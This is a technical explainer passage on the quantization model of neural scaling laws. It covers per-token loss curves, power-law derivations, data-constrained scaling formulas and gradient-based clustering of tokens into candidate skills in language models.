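3. The frequency with which tokens use the quanta follows a power law. The k-th quantum has frequency p_k = k^(−(1+α))/ζ(1+α), where α is positive and ζ(1+α) is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1.

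The simplest derivation also assumes that each token uses exactly one quantum and that learning any quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. If a model has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is a plus b − a times the share of tokens that use the remaining quanta. That share is the sum of p_k over all k greater than n. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a)·n^(−α) / (α·ζ(1+α)).

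The excess loss, meaning the loss above the floor a, therefore falls as n^(−α).

Suppose α is 0.5 and each quantum lowers the loss on its tokens by 4. The most common quantum then accounts for 38% of tokens, the tenth for 1.2% and the hundredth for 0.04%. After 100 quanta, about 7.7% of tokens depend on a quantum the model hasn't learned, so the excess loss is 0.31. Learning the next quantum lowers the average loss by only 0.0015.

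In this example, a single acquisition is visible in the average loss only if a large share of tokens depend on it. The formation of induction heads is one such case, because a model can use copying in many kinds of text.

Michaud and colleagues also tried other assumptions about how much each quantum lowers the loss. They still got a power law, in one case with a small logarithmic correction.

### From quanta to model size and data

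Michaud and colleagues convert n into a number of parameters by assuming that every quantum takes up the same number, C. A model with N parameters can then learn roughly N/C quanta, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α).

To derive how loss scales with data, they assume that a model learns a quantum once the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. A training set of D tokens contains about D·p_k examples of quantum k, so the last quantum the model learns, n, satisfies D·p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^(−(1+α)), n is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)). Excess loss is proportional to n^(−α), so it falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

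This exponent is always smaller than α because each quantum on the list is rarer than the one before it. Doubling the number of quanta takes twice as many parameters but more than twice as much data. The table shows this for α = 0.5, with invented values of 1,000 parameters and 100 examples per quantum.

| Quanta learned | Parameters needed | Training tokens needed | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
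| 100 | 100,000 | 260,000 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 260 million | 0.031 |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 260 billion | 0.0031 |

Cutting the excess loss to a tenth takes 100 times as many parameters or 1,000 times as much data, provided there is enough of the other.

The exponent for training steps is also α/(1+α) if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k. The two-weight network behaves this way. If only a fraction p of the examples involve its pattern, the average gradient is multiplied by p and the whole S-shaped curve takes 1/p times as long.

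### A test with 500 small tasks

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks. Each input has 500 control bits, which indicate the subtask to perform, and 100 random bits. For each subtask, the network must report the parity of a particular set of three random bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

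The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. On each subtask, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of subtask frequency, and the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly. Networks also learned more subtasks when they were larger or had more training data, and in each case the average loss followed a power law.

The exponents didn't match the theory exactly. For training steps, the theory predicted 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45. One reason is that the time to learn a subtask was proportional to p^(−0.81) instead of p^(−1), so rare subtasks took less extra time than expected. Correcting for this would raise the prediction only to about 0.35. Some of the remaining gap may come from having a finite list of subtasks, because the loss then falls faster than a power law as the network nears the end of the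 list.

The exponent for training data was also too high when α was small. Michaud and colleagues suspect this is because they recorded each network's performance when its average test loss was lowest, before it had learned some of the rarer subtasks. When they included the subtasks learned later, the total number learned was close to the predicted D^(1/(1+α)).

The experiment shows that abrupt gains can produce a smooth power law in a real neural network. However, the researchers designed the data. They defined the subtasks, set their frequencies to follow a power law, and made each input depend on one subtask. They also chose parity, a problem known for sudden learning. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), earlier work traced the sharp transitions in learning parity to an internal signal that grows gradually without showing in the loss.

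### Do the exponents match language models?

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for model size in the Pythia models, using the six smallest of seven models because the largest, with 6.4 billion parameters, did not fit the trend. If the quantization model is right, α is also 0.083, which implies a very long list of quanta. A model that had learned the million most common quanta would still lack the one needed for about 30% of tokens.

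The same α predicts an exponent of about 0.077 for training steps, but the measured values were lower, between 0.037 and 0.06. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076 for model size, which predicts 0.071 for data, but they measured a higher value, 0.095. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from several other studies and concluded that the evidence was too messy to support or contradict their model.

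Token losses in the Pythia models are also distributed in a more complicated way than losses in the parity experiment. If every quantum lowered the loss from the same b to the same a, token losses would cluster around those two values, but Michaud and colleagues found no such pair of peaks. This counts against the simplest version of the quantization model, but not against versions in which a and b vary or predictions depend on several quanta.

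The researchers looked for more direct evidence by grouping tokens with similar loss gradients and checking whether the group sizes followed a power law. The slope was about −1.24, compared with an expected −1.08. Because the uncertainty was at least 0.2, this result is compatible with the model but is only a weak test of it.

### Why researchers still use it

Researchers now use the quantization model to answer questions for which the older formulas have no explanation. One is how to train a model when new text is scarce and it must read the same text many times. The standard "Chinchilla" formula adds separate terms for the number of parameters N and the amount of data, here the number of unique tokens U:

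L = E + A/N^α + B/U^β.

Because the terms are separate, adding data should lower the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* with five model sizes (72 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and four datasets (100 to 400 million unique tokens), tuning the training settings for all 20 combinations. Larger models gained more from extra data than smaller ones.

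The quantization model predicts an interaction of this kind because parameters and data both limit the same quantity, the number of quanta learned. A small model that has run out of room can't benefit from examples of further quanta. Xu and colleagues combined the two limits in a "Quanta" formula:

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α.

They then proposed a more flexible version, called SoftQ:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

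The constant ρ controls how sharply training switches from being limited by parameters to being limited by data. If ρ is 1, SoftQ is the same as the Quanta formula. As ρ grows very large, the loss comes to depend only on the scarcer resource, as in the original quantization model. The table gives each formula's typical (root-mean-square) error, first when fitted to all 20 combinations and then when used to predict the results for 400 million tokens from those for smaller datasets.

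| Formula | Constants fitted | Error on all 20 | Error on 400 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The Quanta formula outperformed the Chinchilla formula with one fewer constant, and SoftQ also had the lowest error on a separate set of runs by other researchers. This is good evidence that parameters and data limit learning jointly, at least in models of this size trained repeatedly on a small amount of text. It isn't evidence that learning is discrete, because the formulas would be the same if *n* measured a continuous quantity.

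Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) used the quantization model in *Olmo Hybrid* to explain the effect of a change in architecture. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model in which recurrent layers replaced three-quarters of the attention layers. Recurrent layers process text in order while updating a fixed-size memory. The hybrid matched a comparable transformer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens.

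Theoretical work had already shown that hybrids can express some computations that transformers can't, including some related to running computer code. But it wasn't clear why this should help on a test of general knowledge. Merrill and colleagues assumed that an architecture can't fully express a fraction ε of the quanta. A model may still approximate one of these quanta, perhaps with a large lookup table, but this takes more parameters or more training examples.

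Suppose α is 0.5 and an inexpressible quantum takes ten times as many parameters as an expressible one. If ε falls from 20% to 10%, the average number of parameters per quantum falls from 2.8 to 1.9 times the number for an expressible one, and the excess loss at any given model size is 18% lower. The reduction also frees parameters for quanta that both architectures can express, which speeds up their learning. The exponent stays the same, since it depends only on how common the quanta are.

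To test this, Merrill and colleagues trained smaller models, with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to the results. The two architectures had statistically indistinguishable exponents, as the theory predicts. With the exponents fixed, the hybrid had a lower data coefficient (83.7 against 94.9), and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The other coefficients showed no clear difference. These results would fit the theory best if inexpressible quanta needed more data but not more parameters.

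Other results fit less well. The researchers set both exponents to 0.22 for the comparison, but in the quantization model a size exponent of 0.22 implies a data exponent of 0.18. A version of the recurrent layer that theorists consider less expressive performed about as well, which suggests something other than expressivity may explain the hybrid's advantage. Merrill and colleagues call their account a plausible conceptual explanation and advise against relying on its exact numbers. They did not measure which quanta either model had learned.

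### Power laws without all-or-nothing learning

The exponents of the quantization model don't depend on its most distinctive assumption, that a model learns each pattern abruptly. Suppose instead that a model learns every pattern gradually, with no single moment at which it acquires the pattern. After m examples of a pattern, the excess loss on the pattern's tokens has fallen to a fraction f(m) = 1/(1 + m/τ) of its starting value. If τ is 100, the excess loss is at 90% of its starting value after 11 examples, 50% after 100 and 10% after 900.

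If the frequencies follow the same power law as before, pattern k has appeared about D·p_k times after D tokens. The average excess loss is

(b − a) · Σ p_k·f(D·p_k).

If we replace the sum with an integral and measure k in units of D^(1/(1+α)), the average loss becomes D^(−α/(1+α)) times a factor that doesn't depend on D. It therefore follows a power law with the same exponent as in the all-or-nothing case. For α = 0.5, the gradual learner's excess loss is 21% higher than the all-or-nothing learner's at every amount of data, so the two curves are parallel lines on logarithmic axes.

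The S-shaped curve of the two-weight network would also give this exponent. Almost any other curve would too, as long as progress on a pattern depends on the number of examples and the loss eventually falls fast enough.

The power law thus comes from the frequencies of the quanta, not from their discreteness. If each quantum were half as common as the one before, learning one more would halve the excess loss. The excess loss would fall exponentially with model size, even though each gain would still be abrupt.

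Power laws also follow from theories that contain no quanta, several of which Michaud and colleagues describe. Sharma and Kaplan treat learning as approximating a smooth function, with an exponent that depends on the number of dimensions in which the data vary. The reasoning resembles covering a space with tiles. If each tile is one-tenth as wide, a line needs ten times as many tiles, a flat surface 100 times as many and a three-dimensional space 1,000 times as many. Accuracy therefore improves as a power of the number of tiles, and more slowly in higher dimensions.

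Other theories start from kernel methods, which make predictions for a new example based on its similarity to the training examples. The function a kernel method has to learn can be split into components called eigenmodes. The method makes continuous progress on all of them, but learns those with larger eigenvalues faster. Bordelon and colleagues write the error as a sum over these components, much as the error in the quantization model is a sum over quanta. Bahri and colleagues relate the exponents to a power law in the eigenvalues, and Maloney and colleagues derive a joint law for parameters and data from an exactly solvable model.

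Some of the theories involve discrete learning, and Michaud and colleagues consider Hutter's the closest to their own. In Hutter's model, a learner acquires a feature as soon as it appears once in the training data. The average learning curve follows a power law, but individual runs vary widely because chance determines when a rare feature first appears. The quantization model reduces this variation by requiring many examples.

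Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might explain language models more simply than a very large number of discrete quanta. Either is compatible with a power law in the average loss. Telling them apart requires measuring the loss on individual tokens, preferably in several training runs with different seeds, because a sharp drop in a single run could be noise.

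## Does the loss on individual tokens fall in steps?

Wang and colleagues recorded the loss on individual tokens throughout the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They concluded that the loss on a typical token stays level, drops within a limited part of training and then levels off again. They argue that the average loss follows a power law because these drops happen at different times, many early in training and progressively fewer later.

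They weighed this against two other explanations. The power law might come from features of the training procedure, such as step sizes or noise. Or the loss on each token might follow its own power law, which would make the average smooth too.

### Fitting a curve to each token

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), that rises from 0 to 1. For each token in context, Wang and colleagues fit an upside-down sigmoid to the loss ℓ at training step *a*:

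ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ·[1 − σ(λ(a − τ))].

The *learning time* τ is the center of the drop, where the loss falls fastest. Δ is the size of the drop, and ℓ_post is the loss after it. λ is the sharpness of the drop, and the middle 80% of the drop takes 4.4/λ steps.

Suppose the loss on a token falls from 3 to 1, which raises the token's probability from 5% to 37%. If τ is 4,000 steps and λ is 2 per thousand steps, the loss is 2.96 at step 2,000, 2.0 at step 4,000 and 1.04 at step 6,000. The middle 80% of the drop takes 2,200 steps.

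Wang and colleagues use the sigmoid as a simple way to find the main drop in a noisy curve, and they don't claim that learning follows this exact formula. They let Δ be negative, so the formula can also describe a token whose loss rises.

### From single drops to the average loss

The slope of a sigmoid is a single hump, which Wang and colleagues call a learning pulse. A token's loss falls at a rate of

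Δ·λ·σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)), where z = λ(a − τ).

The rate peaks at Δλ/4 when a = τ, and the area under the hump is Δ.

Three tokens from the sentence about Marta and Paul show how pulses combine. Suppose each token has a drop of 2 and a sharpness of 2 per thousand steps, but the learning time is 2,000 steps for "a", 4,000 for "and", and 10,000 for "book". The table gives how fast each loss falls, in nats per thousand steps.

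| Step | "a" | "and" | "book" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 3,000 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 7,000 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The last column consists of three copies of one pulse, each centered on a learning time and divided by three. With a million tokens the copies overlap, and the average loss falls fastest where learning times are most crowded. Mathematically, the slope of the average loss is the *convolution* of the distribution of learning times, p, with the shared pulse, g:

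−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ)·g(a − τ) dτ.

If the pulse is narrow, the slope has nearly the same shape as p, so the average loss can follow a power law only if the learning times do too. For example, if the loss above the floor falls as a^(−0.5), its slope falls as a^(−1.5), and learning times must be about 32 times as sparse at step 100,000 as at step 10,000.

### What the training runs showed

Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, including books, papers, mathematics and code. The average of the fitted sigmoids over all tokens closely matched the measured loss. The distribution of learning times had a heavy tail that roughly followed a power law. Combining this distribution with one shared pulse also reproduced the slope of the average loss.

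They repeated the analysis with two large sets of runs. In the first, they trained a 290-million-parameter model 50 times on 1 to 35 billion tokens. In the second, they trained 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. They tuned the training settings and used the best results at each amount of data or each model size. In the formula, *a* stands for the amount of data in the first set and the computation per token in the second. The reconstruction worked about as well in both.

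The project included more than 110 runs, but few of them help determine whether a model learns abruptly during training. In the set of 60 models, a token's "learning time" is the model size at which its loss falls fastest, which does not measure how quickly any one model learned it. The evidence about training steps comes mainly from the 1.5-billion-parameter run.

Wang and colleagues used two extra runs to compare the same tokens across three random seeds. In the examples they show, the loss drops at similar times and with a similar shape in all three runs, which is evidence against noise as the cause. These loss curves also don't look like power laws. Wang and colleagues sort tokens by learning time into four groups: learned, early-learning, late-learning and unlearned.

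They also tested the explanation by controlling the difficulty of the data. They trained a small eight-layer transformer to evaluate arithmetic expressions at ten levels of complexity, counting only the final answer toward the loss. When all ten levels were equally common, the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. Answers to simple expressions improved first and those to complex ones last. This is good evidence that the spread of learning times can determine the shape of the average loss, at least on a task where each example has one correct answer.

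### How wide are the drops?

Whether the drops are abrupt depends on how long they take compared with the whole training run. Wang and colleagues report a median sharpness of 0.313 for natural text, which means the middle 80% of a typical drop lasts about 14 units of time, but they don't state the unit. If it is the interval between checkpoints, that part of the drop spans about 14 checkpoints, which could be a small or large share of training depending on how many checkpoints they saved.

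The median drop is 0.815, which slightly more than doubles a token's probability if the loss is in nats. The average loss falls much further over training, from about 10.8 nats at the start to usually only a few. The fits therefore probably leave out much of the steep initial fall, and the typical "learning event" is a moderate improvement on a token the model already predicts far better than chance.

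Many tokens also have early learning times, which makes the first plateau hard to see. A drop that lasts 14 units and is centered 5 units into training is already under way when training starts. The observed curve falls quickly and then levels off, and many formulas besides the sigmoid would fit it.

### How good are the fits?

Wang and colleagues show 50 individual curves from the 1.5-billion-parameter run, five from each of ten periods of training. Sigmoids fit these curves well, but the researchers picked examples with a strong signal. They do not report how well a sigmoid fits the typical token of natural text.

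They do report how well the method reproduces the slope of the *average* loss in a 19-million-parameter model. It explains 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation, depending on the dataset and tokenizer. However, this doesn't show that the individual fits are good, because a fit that is too high on one token can cancel one that is too low on another.

The reconstruction also doesn't show that the drops are narrow. Suppose the density of learning times falls as τ^(−1.5), as in the earlier example. Wider drops smooth this distribution, but it still looks much like a power law. Even if the middle 80% of each drop lasted half as long as all the training before the drop's center, the smoothing would change the slope by only about 10%. The reconstruction would therefore succeed even for tokens that most people would say the model learned gradually.

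Part of the agreement is almost automatic, because the slope of the average loss is the average of the slopes on individual tokens, and each learning time marks where one of those slopes is steepest. Adding the tokens back together should recover the total unless something else changes over training, such as the size of the drops. If tokens learned late had much larger drops than tokens learned early, using the same pulse for every token would give the wrong slope. The successful reconstruction therefore shows that progress slows mainly because fewer tokens improve late in training, rather than because each improvement is smaller.

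Wang and colleagues give separate evidence that the pulses have similar shapes. They divided natural text into seven categories, such as mathematics and code, and compared each category's average pulse with the overall average. The cosine similarity was at least 0.999 for every category. This is a close match, since two sigmoid pulses would score only 0.91 if one were twice as wide as the other. But these are averages over many tokens, which can agree even when individual tokens vary widely. The pulses are also the slopes of fitted sigmoids, so apart from height and width they have the same shape by definition.

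### Steps or the logarithm of steps?

The same loss curve can look like a sudden drop on one time axis and a slow decline on another. The excess loss of the gradual learner described earlier falls as 1/(1 + m/τ) after *m* examples of a pattern. This curve falls fastest at the start when plotted against *m*, with no plateau before the drop, but it is exactly a sigmoid centered at τ when plotted against the logarithm of *m*. A researcher who fitted a sigmoid on the logarithmic axis would get a perfect fit and a definite learning time, even though the middle 80% of the drop lasts from about τ/9 to 9τ, an 81-fold increase in the number of examples.

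Wang and colleagues avoid this problem because their formula uses the number of steps, not its logarithm. A plateau followed by a drop in their data is therefore more meaningful. Using the number of steps also makes the shared pulse harder to reconcile with the simplest theory of abrupt learning. In the two-weight network, a rarer pattern stretches the whole S-shaped curve, so late drops last longer than early ones. Such pulses would have the same width on a logarithmic axis but not on an ordinary one.

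In the arithmetic experiment, how sharply the loss fell was not strongly related to when it fell, and in the natural-text run Wang and colleagues found similar pulses for tokens learned at different times. If late drops take no more steps than early ones, something other than waiting for enough examples must delay them. The model may have to learn something else first.

### Evidence for power laws on single tokens

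*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reports a different result for OLMo-2 models trained on several amounts of data. The loss curves for single tokens were noisy and varied, and no obvious formula described them all, though power laws fit a substantial fraction of them well. The familiar smooth curve appeared only after averaging over enough tokens.

In both studies, the averaged loss curve is much more regular than the curves of most individual tokens. The studies differ on the shape of those individual curves, and neither result is conclusive. A short, noisy stretch of a falling curve may fit a sigmoid and a power law about equally well. A fair comparison would fit both formulas to the early checkpoints of each token's curve and see which better predicts the later ones. Wang and colleagues have published the loss curves of a million tokens, so other researchers could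 run this test.

A power law also needn't come from patterns that differ in frequency. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, trace it to the softmax function, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities. To give one token nearly all the probability, the model must make its scores very large. If β is the typical size of the scores, the loss shrinks as 1/β while the gradient shrinks as 1/β². Growth therefore slows down:

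dβ/dt ∝ 1/β², so β ∝ t^(1/3) and the loss ∝ t^(−1/3).

Halving the loss takes eight times as many steps, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of 1/3. The researchers found this in a one-layer network whose data contained no power law, and they report the same exponent in Pythia models. Michaud and colleagues measured much smaller exponents for training steps in Pythia, from 0.037 to 0.06, although such estimates depend heavily on the floor subtracted from the loss. Under this theory, the loss on different tokens could still drop at different times.

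### Earlier studies of single tokens

Researchers were tracking individual tokens before anyone used them to explain the power law. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) examined about 100,000 tokens in context from books, using OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. It tracked each token's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, fitted a straight line to the perplexity over training, and then classified the token as stagnated, still improving or getting worse.

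Only about 60% of tokens fit any of the three classes, and the curves of the rest were too irregular to classify. Fitting a straight line also can't show whether the loss dropped sharply once or declined steadily. The study is more informative about model size. When Xia and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the same average perplexity, each class of tokens had nearly the same perplexity in all of them, with some exceptions. Learning on these tokens therefore seems to depend more on how well the model predicts text overall than on how large it is.

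Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, give firmer evidence that loss curves agree between seeds. They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, with different starting weights and data order each time, and measured the loss on a million tokens at 222 checkpoints. Many tokens had sudden rises and falls in loss that recurred across runs. Typically, a token's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens.

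The runs used different data orders, so the examples in a particular batch can't explain changes that recur in every run. Chang and colleagues infer that some learning becomes possible only once the model has reached a certain state. Their result supports the claim that token loss curves have real structure, but it doesn't show that a single drop is the right way to describe them.

They fitted the loss on individual tokens with a flexible curve of 25 segments against the logarithm of training steps, rather than a sigmoid, because the loss curves sometimes have both peaks and dips. A token's "age of acquisition" is the first point at which the fitted curve gets halfway from chance to its lowest loss. These ages correlated at 0.84 between runs, so the timing is fairly reproducible.

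But a model can reach the halfway point without having learned to use the context. For example, if a token makes up one in 1,000 tokens of text and its loss eventually reaches 3, the halfway point between chance (10.8) and that final loss is 6.9. A model that predicts the token only from its frequency would already have a loss of 6.9. This may be one reason a token's frequency alone explained 76% of the variation in age of acquisition.

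Some tokens received an early age of acquisition even though the model never learned to predict them. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that were very unlikely given the preceding words but had some of the earliest ages of acquisition. For 96% of them, the loss never improved on chance by more than 5%. Any method that gives every token an age of acquisition needs a separate check that the model learned to predict the token.

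### Training on what the model is about to learn

Learning times may be useful even if the sigmoid is only a rough description. Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated learning times for a billion tokens of candidate training data. They sorted the passages into ten groups by the share of tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more text from the groups with the highest shares and less from those with the lowest. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

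In a second experiment, the mixture changed during training. After 1,000 steps, the training program began favoring the passages whose loss it predicted would fall most in the next period. Over a 5-billion-token run, the model reached a given loss about 1.12 times as fast.

Neither gain is strong evidence that the loss on individual tokens falls in steps. The changing mixture relied on power laws fitted to whole passages, not on sigmoids fitted to tokens. In the first experiment, a passage would also score highly if the loss on its tokens fell gradually but fastest during the chosen period. The experiments show that it helps to know when a model improves on a piece of text, whether or not the improvement is abrupt.

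Wang and colleagues tested the reweighting more directly on the arithmetic task. They resumed training a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through a run. Each time, they shifted 10 percentage points of the data toward examples that the earlier run had learned just after that point. The model reached its target loss 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times as fast, respectively. The drops in loss came earlier but were no steeper. Examples that the earlier run had learned much sooner or much later helped little and occasionally did harm.

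Learning times from one run can be applied to another only if the order of learning stays similar when the data changes. Wang and colleagues compared two arithmetic runs, one with equal numbers of simple and complex expressions and one with mostly simple ones. Across about 6,000 examples, the correlation between the two learning orders was 0.87, and the orders differed more for examples learned late. A learning time measured in one run is therefore a rough guide to the learning time in another.

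### From tokens to units

Even if we knew exactly when a model learned each token, we couldn't identify the units it acquires from those times alone, because the loss may fall at the same time on tokens that depend on unrelated units. The distribution of learning times is a count of tokens, so we can't use it to work out how many units there are or how often the model uses each one.

A sigmoid can also describe only one drop in loss, but a token that depends on several units may have more than one. The loss on "Marta", for example, dropped by 6.2 around step 2,000 and by 4.5 around step 9,000. To explain why learning times have a heavy tail, Wang and colleagues assume that a token becomes easy only after the model has learned every regularity needed to predict it. On this assumption, the learning time of "Marta" should be 9,000. But the fitted sigmoid may follow the larger drop, around step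 2,000, or merge the two into one wide drop whose center may match neither.

Chang and colleagues point out that a model could also have the same loss on a token at two points in training but predict it differently, first from the word's frequency and later through more sophisticated reasoning. Two tokens with identical loss curves may likewise depend on entirely different weights, so finding out whether they share a unit requires information from inside the model.

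## How does clustering loss gradients pick out candidate units?

Michaud and colleagues' method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), groups tokens that have similar loss gradients. Each group suggests a unit that the model may use to predict all the tokens in it.

They considered two simpler ways of grouping tokens, by the correct answer or by the last few tokens before it. Both can group tokens that require different skills. For example, grouping by the correct answer would put a comma that continues a list with one that ends an opening phrase. The last few tokens may not be enough to tell skills apart either, because the reason for a prediction may lie much earlier in the text.

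### From gradients to groups

QDG has six steps:

1. Choose tokens in context that the model already predicts well.
2. Calculate the loss gradient of each one.
3. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity c of every pair.
5. Convert each similarity to an affinity, w = 1 − arccos(c)/π.
6. Apply spectral clustering to the affinities.

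The fifth step replaces the cosine with the angle between two gradients. The affinity is 1 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0 if they point in opposite directions.

In the earlier model with one weight for a grammatical rule and one for copying, four tokens might have the gradients A = (−3, 0), B = (−6, −2), C = (0, −5) and D = (2, −6). The loss on A and B depends mainly on the grammar weight, and the loss on C and D depends mainly on the copying weight.

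| Pair | Angle | Cosine similarity | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 18° | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| C and D | 18° | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B and C | 72° | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| A and C | 90° | 0 | 0.50 |
| B and D | 90° | 0 | 0.50 |
| A and D | 108° | −0.32 | 0.40 |

Spectral clustering treats the tokens as points in a graph, with a link between each pair as strong as their affinity. A good division cuts weak links and keeps strong ones. Trying every possible division would take far too long with thousands of tokens, so the algorithm gives each token *i* a number v_i and tries to keep strongly linked tokens close together. It looks for numbers that make this sum over all pairs small:

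Σ w_ij·(v_i − v_j)².

The solution comes from a matrix called the *Laplacian*. Each diagonal entry is the total of one token's affinities to the others, and every other entry is minus the affinity of a pair. For the four tokens, the rows are:

- A: (1.8, −0.9, −0.5, −0.4)
- B: (−0.9, 2.0, −0.6, −0.5)
- C: (−0.5, −0.6, 2.0, −0.9)
- D: (−0.4, −0.5, −0.9, 1.8)

Among vectors of the same length, the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues make the sum smallest. The lowest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector gives every token the same number, so it doesn't separate the tokens. The next eigenvalue here is 1.95, with eigenvector (1, 0.62, −0.62, −1). Its entries are positive for A and B and negative for C and D, so the signs recover the two groups.

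Finding more clusters takes more eigenvectors. To find 400 clusters, spectral clustering usually uses the 400 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which give each token 400 coordinates. A simpler algorithm, k-means, then places 400 centers among the tokens, assigns each token to the nearest center and moves each center to the average position of its tokens. It repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. The researcher has to choose the number of clusters beforehand.

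### Why similar gradients might indicate a shared unit

If gradient descent takes a step of size η on token *i* alone, the loss on token *j* changes by about −η·(g_i · g_j), where g_i and g_j are the two tokens' loss gradients before normalization. In the example, the dot product for A and B is 18, so a step on A with η = 0.01 lowers the loss on B by about 0.18. The dot product for A and C is 0, so the same step leaves the loss on C almost unchanged.

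If two predictions rely on the same attention head, changing that head's weights should affect the loss on both, so both gradients should have large entries for those weights. This is the main reason to expect that tokens with similar gradients share a unit.

Researchers also use products of gradients to estimate which training examples influenced a prediction. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes one such method, TracIn, which sums these products over several checkpoints, weighted by step size. QDG uses a single checkpoint, so it measures how two tokens would affect each other at that point, not whether the model learned them together.

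*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three such estimates, including gradient similarity, by retraining GPT-2-type models on controlled selections of data. High-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always have the linguistic or factual property under study. Gradient similarity is therefore evidence that two pieces of text are related for the model, but it doesn't show how they are related.

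### When similar gradients mislead

Two gradients can be similar just because the correct token is the same. Calculating a gradient starts at the model's output with one number for each token in the vocabulary, which is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 95%, that token's number is −0.05, and the other tokens' numbers add up to +0.05. The correct token therefore usually dominates the signal that travels back through the layers, whatever mechanism produced the prediction.

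*Analyzing the Use of Influence Functions for Instance-Specific Data Filtering* (2022) had already found this kind of word matching in translation models. Matching words in the translations strongly affected gradient similarity when the output layer shared its weights with the word embeddings (the tables that turn words into vectors). *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) discusses the related worry that embedding gradients may miss a connection between texts with no words in common.

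Michaud and colleagues leave out the gradients of the embedding and output tables, partly because these may contain more information about the input and output than about the model's internal computation. This removes the most direct source of word matching, but the correct token still affects the attention and MLP gradients they keep.

A few layers can also dominate the comparison. Suppose two tokens have gradients (1, 10) and (−1, 10), with one entry from each of two layers. The first-layer entries have opposite signs, but the cosine similarity of the full gradients is 0.98. In the translation models, the output layer dominated the similarity of a combined gradient even though the other two parts had as many parameters. QDG excludes that layer but joins the gradients from the remaining layers into one vector without putting them on the same scale.

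A third difficulty arises when the model has learned a unit very well. Raising the probability of the correct token from 95% to 99.9% makes the gradient at the output about 50 times smaller. Normalization restores the gradient's length, but its direction now depends on a tiny remaining error, which some weights important to the prediction may barely affect. For example, if an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on the right position, small changes to the weights that control where it attends have almost no effect on the loss, so these weights would contribute little to the gradient.

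### Which tokens were clustered, and what the groups contain

Michaud and colleagues applied QDG to a Pythia model with 19 million parameters, not counting the embedding and output tables. They chose 10,000 tokens from the test set of the Pile, the collection of text and code on which Pythia was trained. Each token had a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning the model gave it a probability of more than 90%. They reasoned that a prediction can be grouped by mechanism only if the model has a working mechanism for it, and that tokens with very low loss are more likely to depend on a single quantum.

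They also excluded tokens that completed a three-token sequence found earlier in the text, because an induction head could predict them. Such tokens are common and might have crowded out other skills. QDG also had trouble grouping them together in early experiments. This failure matters because induction is the best-documented unit in language models. The reason may be that induction applies to any token, so the correct answers differ from one example to the next and the gradients start from different signals.

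The researchers divided the tokens into 400 clusters, averaging 25 tokens each. Most clusters contain predictions of the same token, but on inspection the researchers usually also found a common reason for the predictions. One of the clearest clusters contains different numbers that continue a numerical sequence, so a shared answer can't explain the grouping.

They repeated the procedure on TinyStories-33M, a model trained on simple children's stories, using 10,000 tokens to which the model gave a probability above 50%. One cluster contains "time" after "Once upon a", which the model could have memorized as a phrase. Others contain commas after expressions of time such as "A few moments later", and quotation marks that open a character's speech. The most interesting cluster contains different nouns that refer to something mentioned earlier in the story, such as a sunflower or a wagon.

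The quality of the typical cluster is harder to judge. In Michaud and colleagues' table of similarities, some clusters stand out as distinct blocks, but the researchers warn that others are less distinct. Gordon, Baker and colleagues point out in *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) that the original work doesn't provide the full set of clusters. Liu and colleagues say that the quanta found this way often don't correspond to interpretable skills. Their judgment is harsher than Michaud and colleagues' own, and a few examples can't settle which is right.

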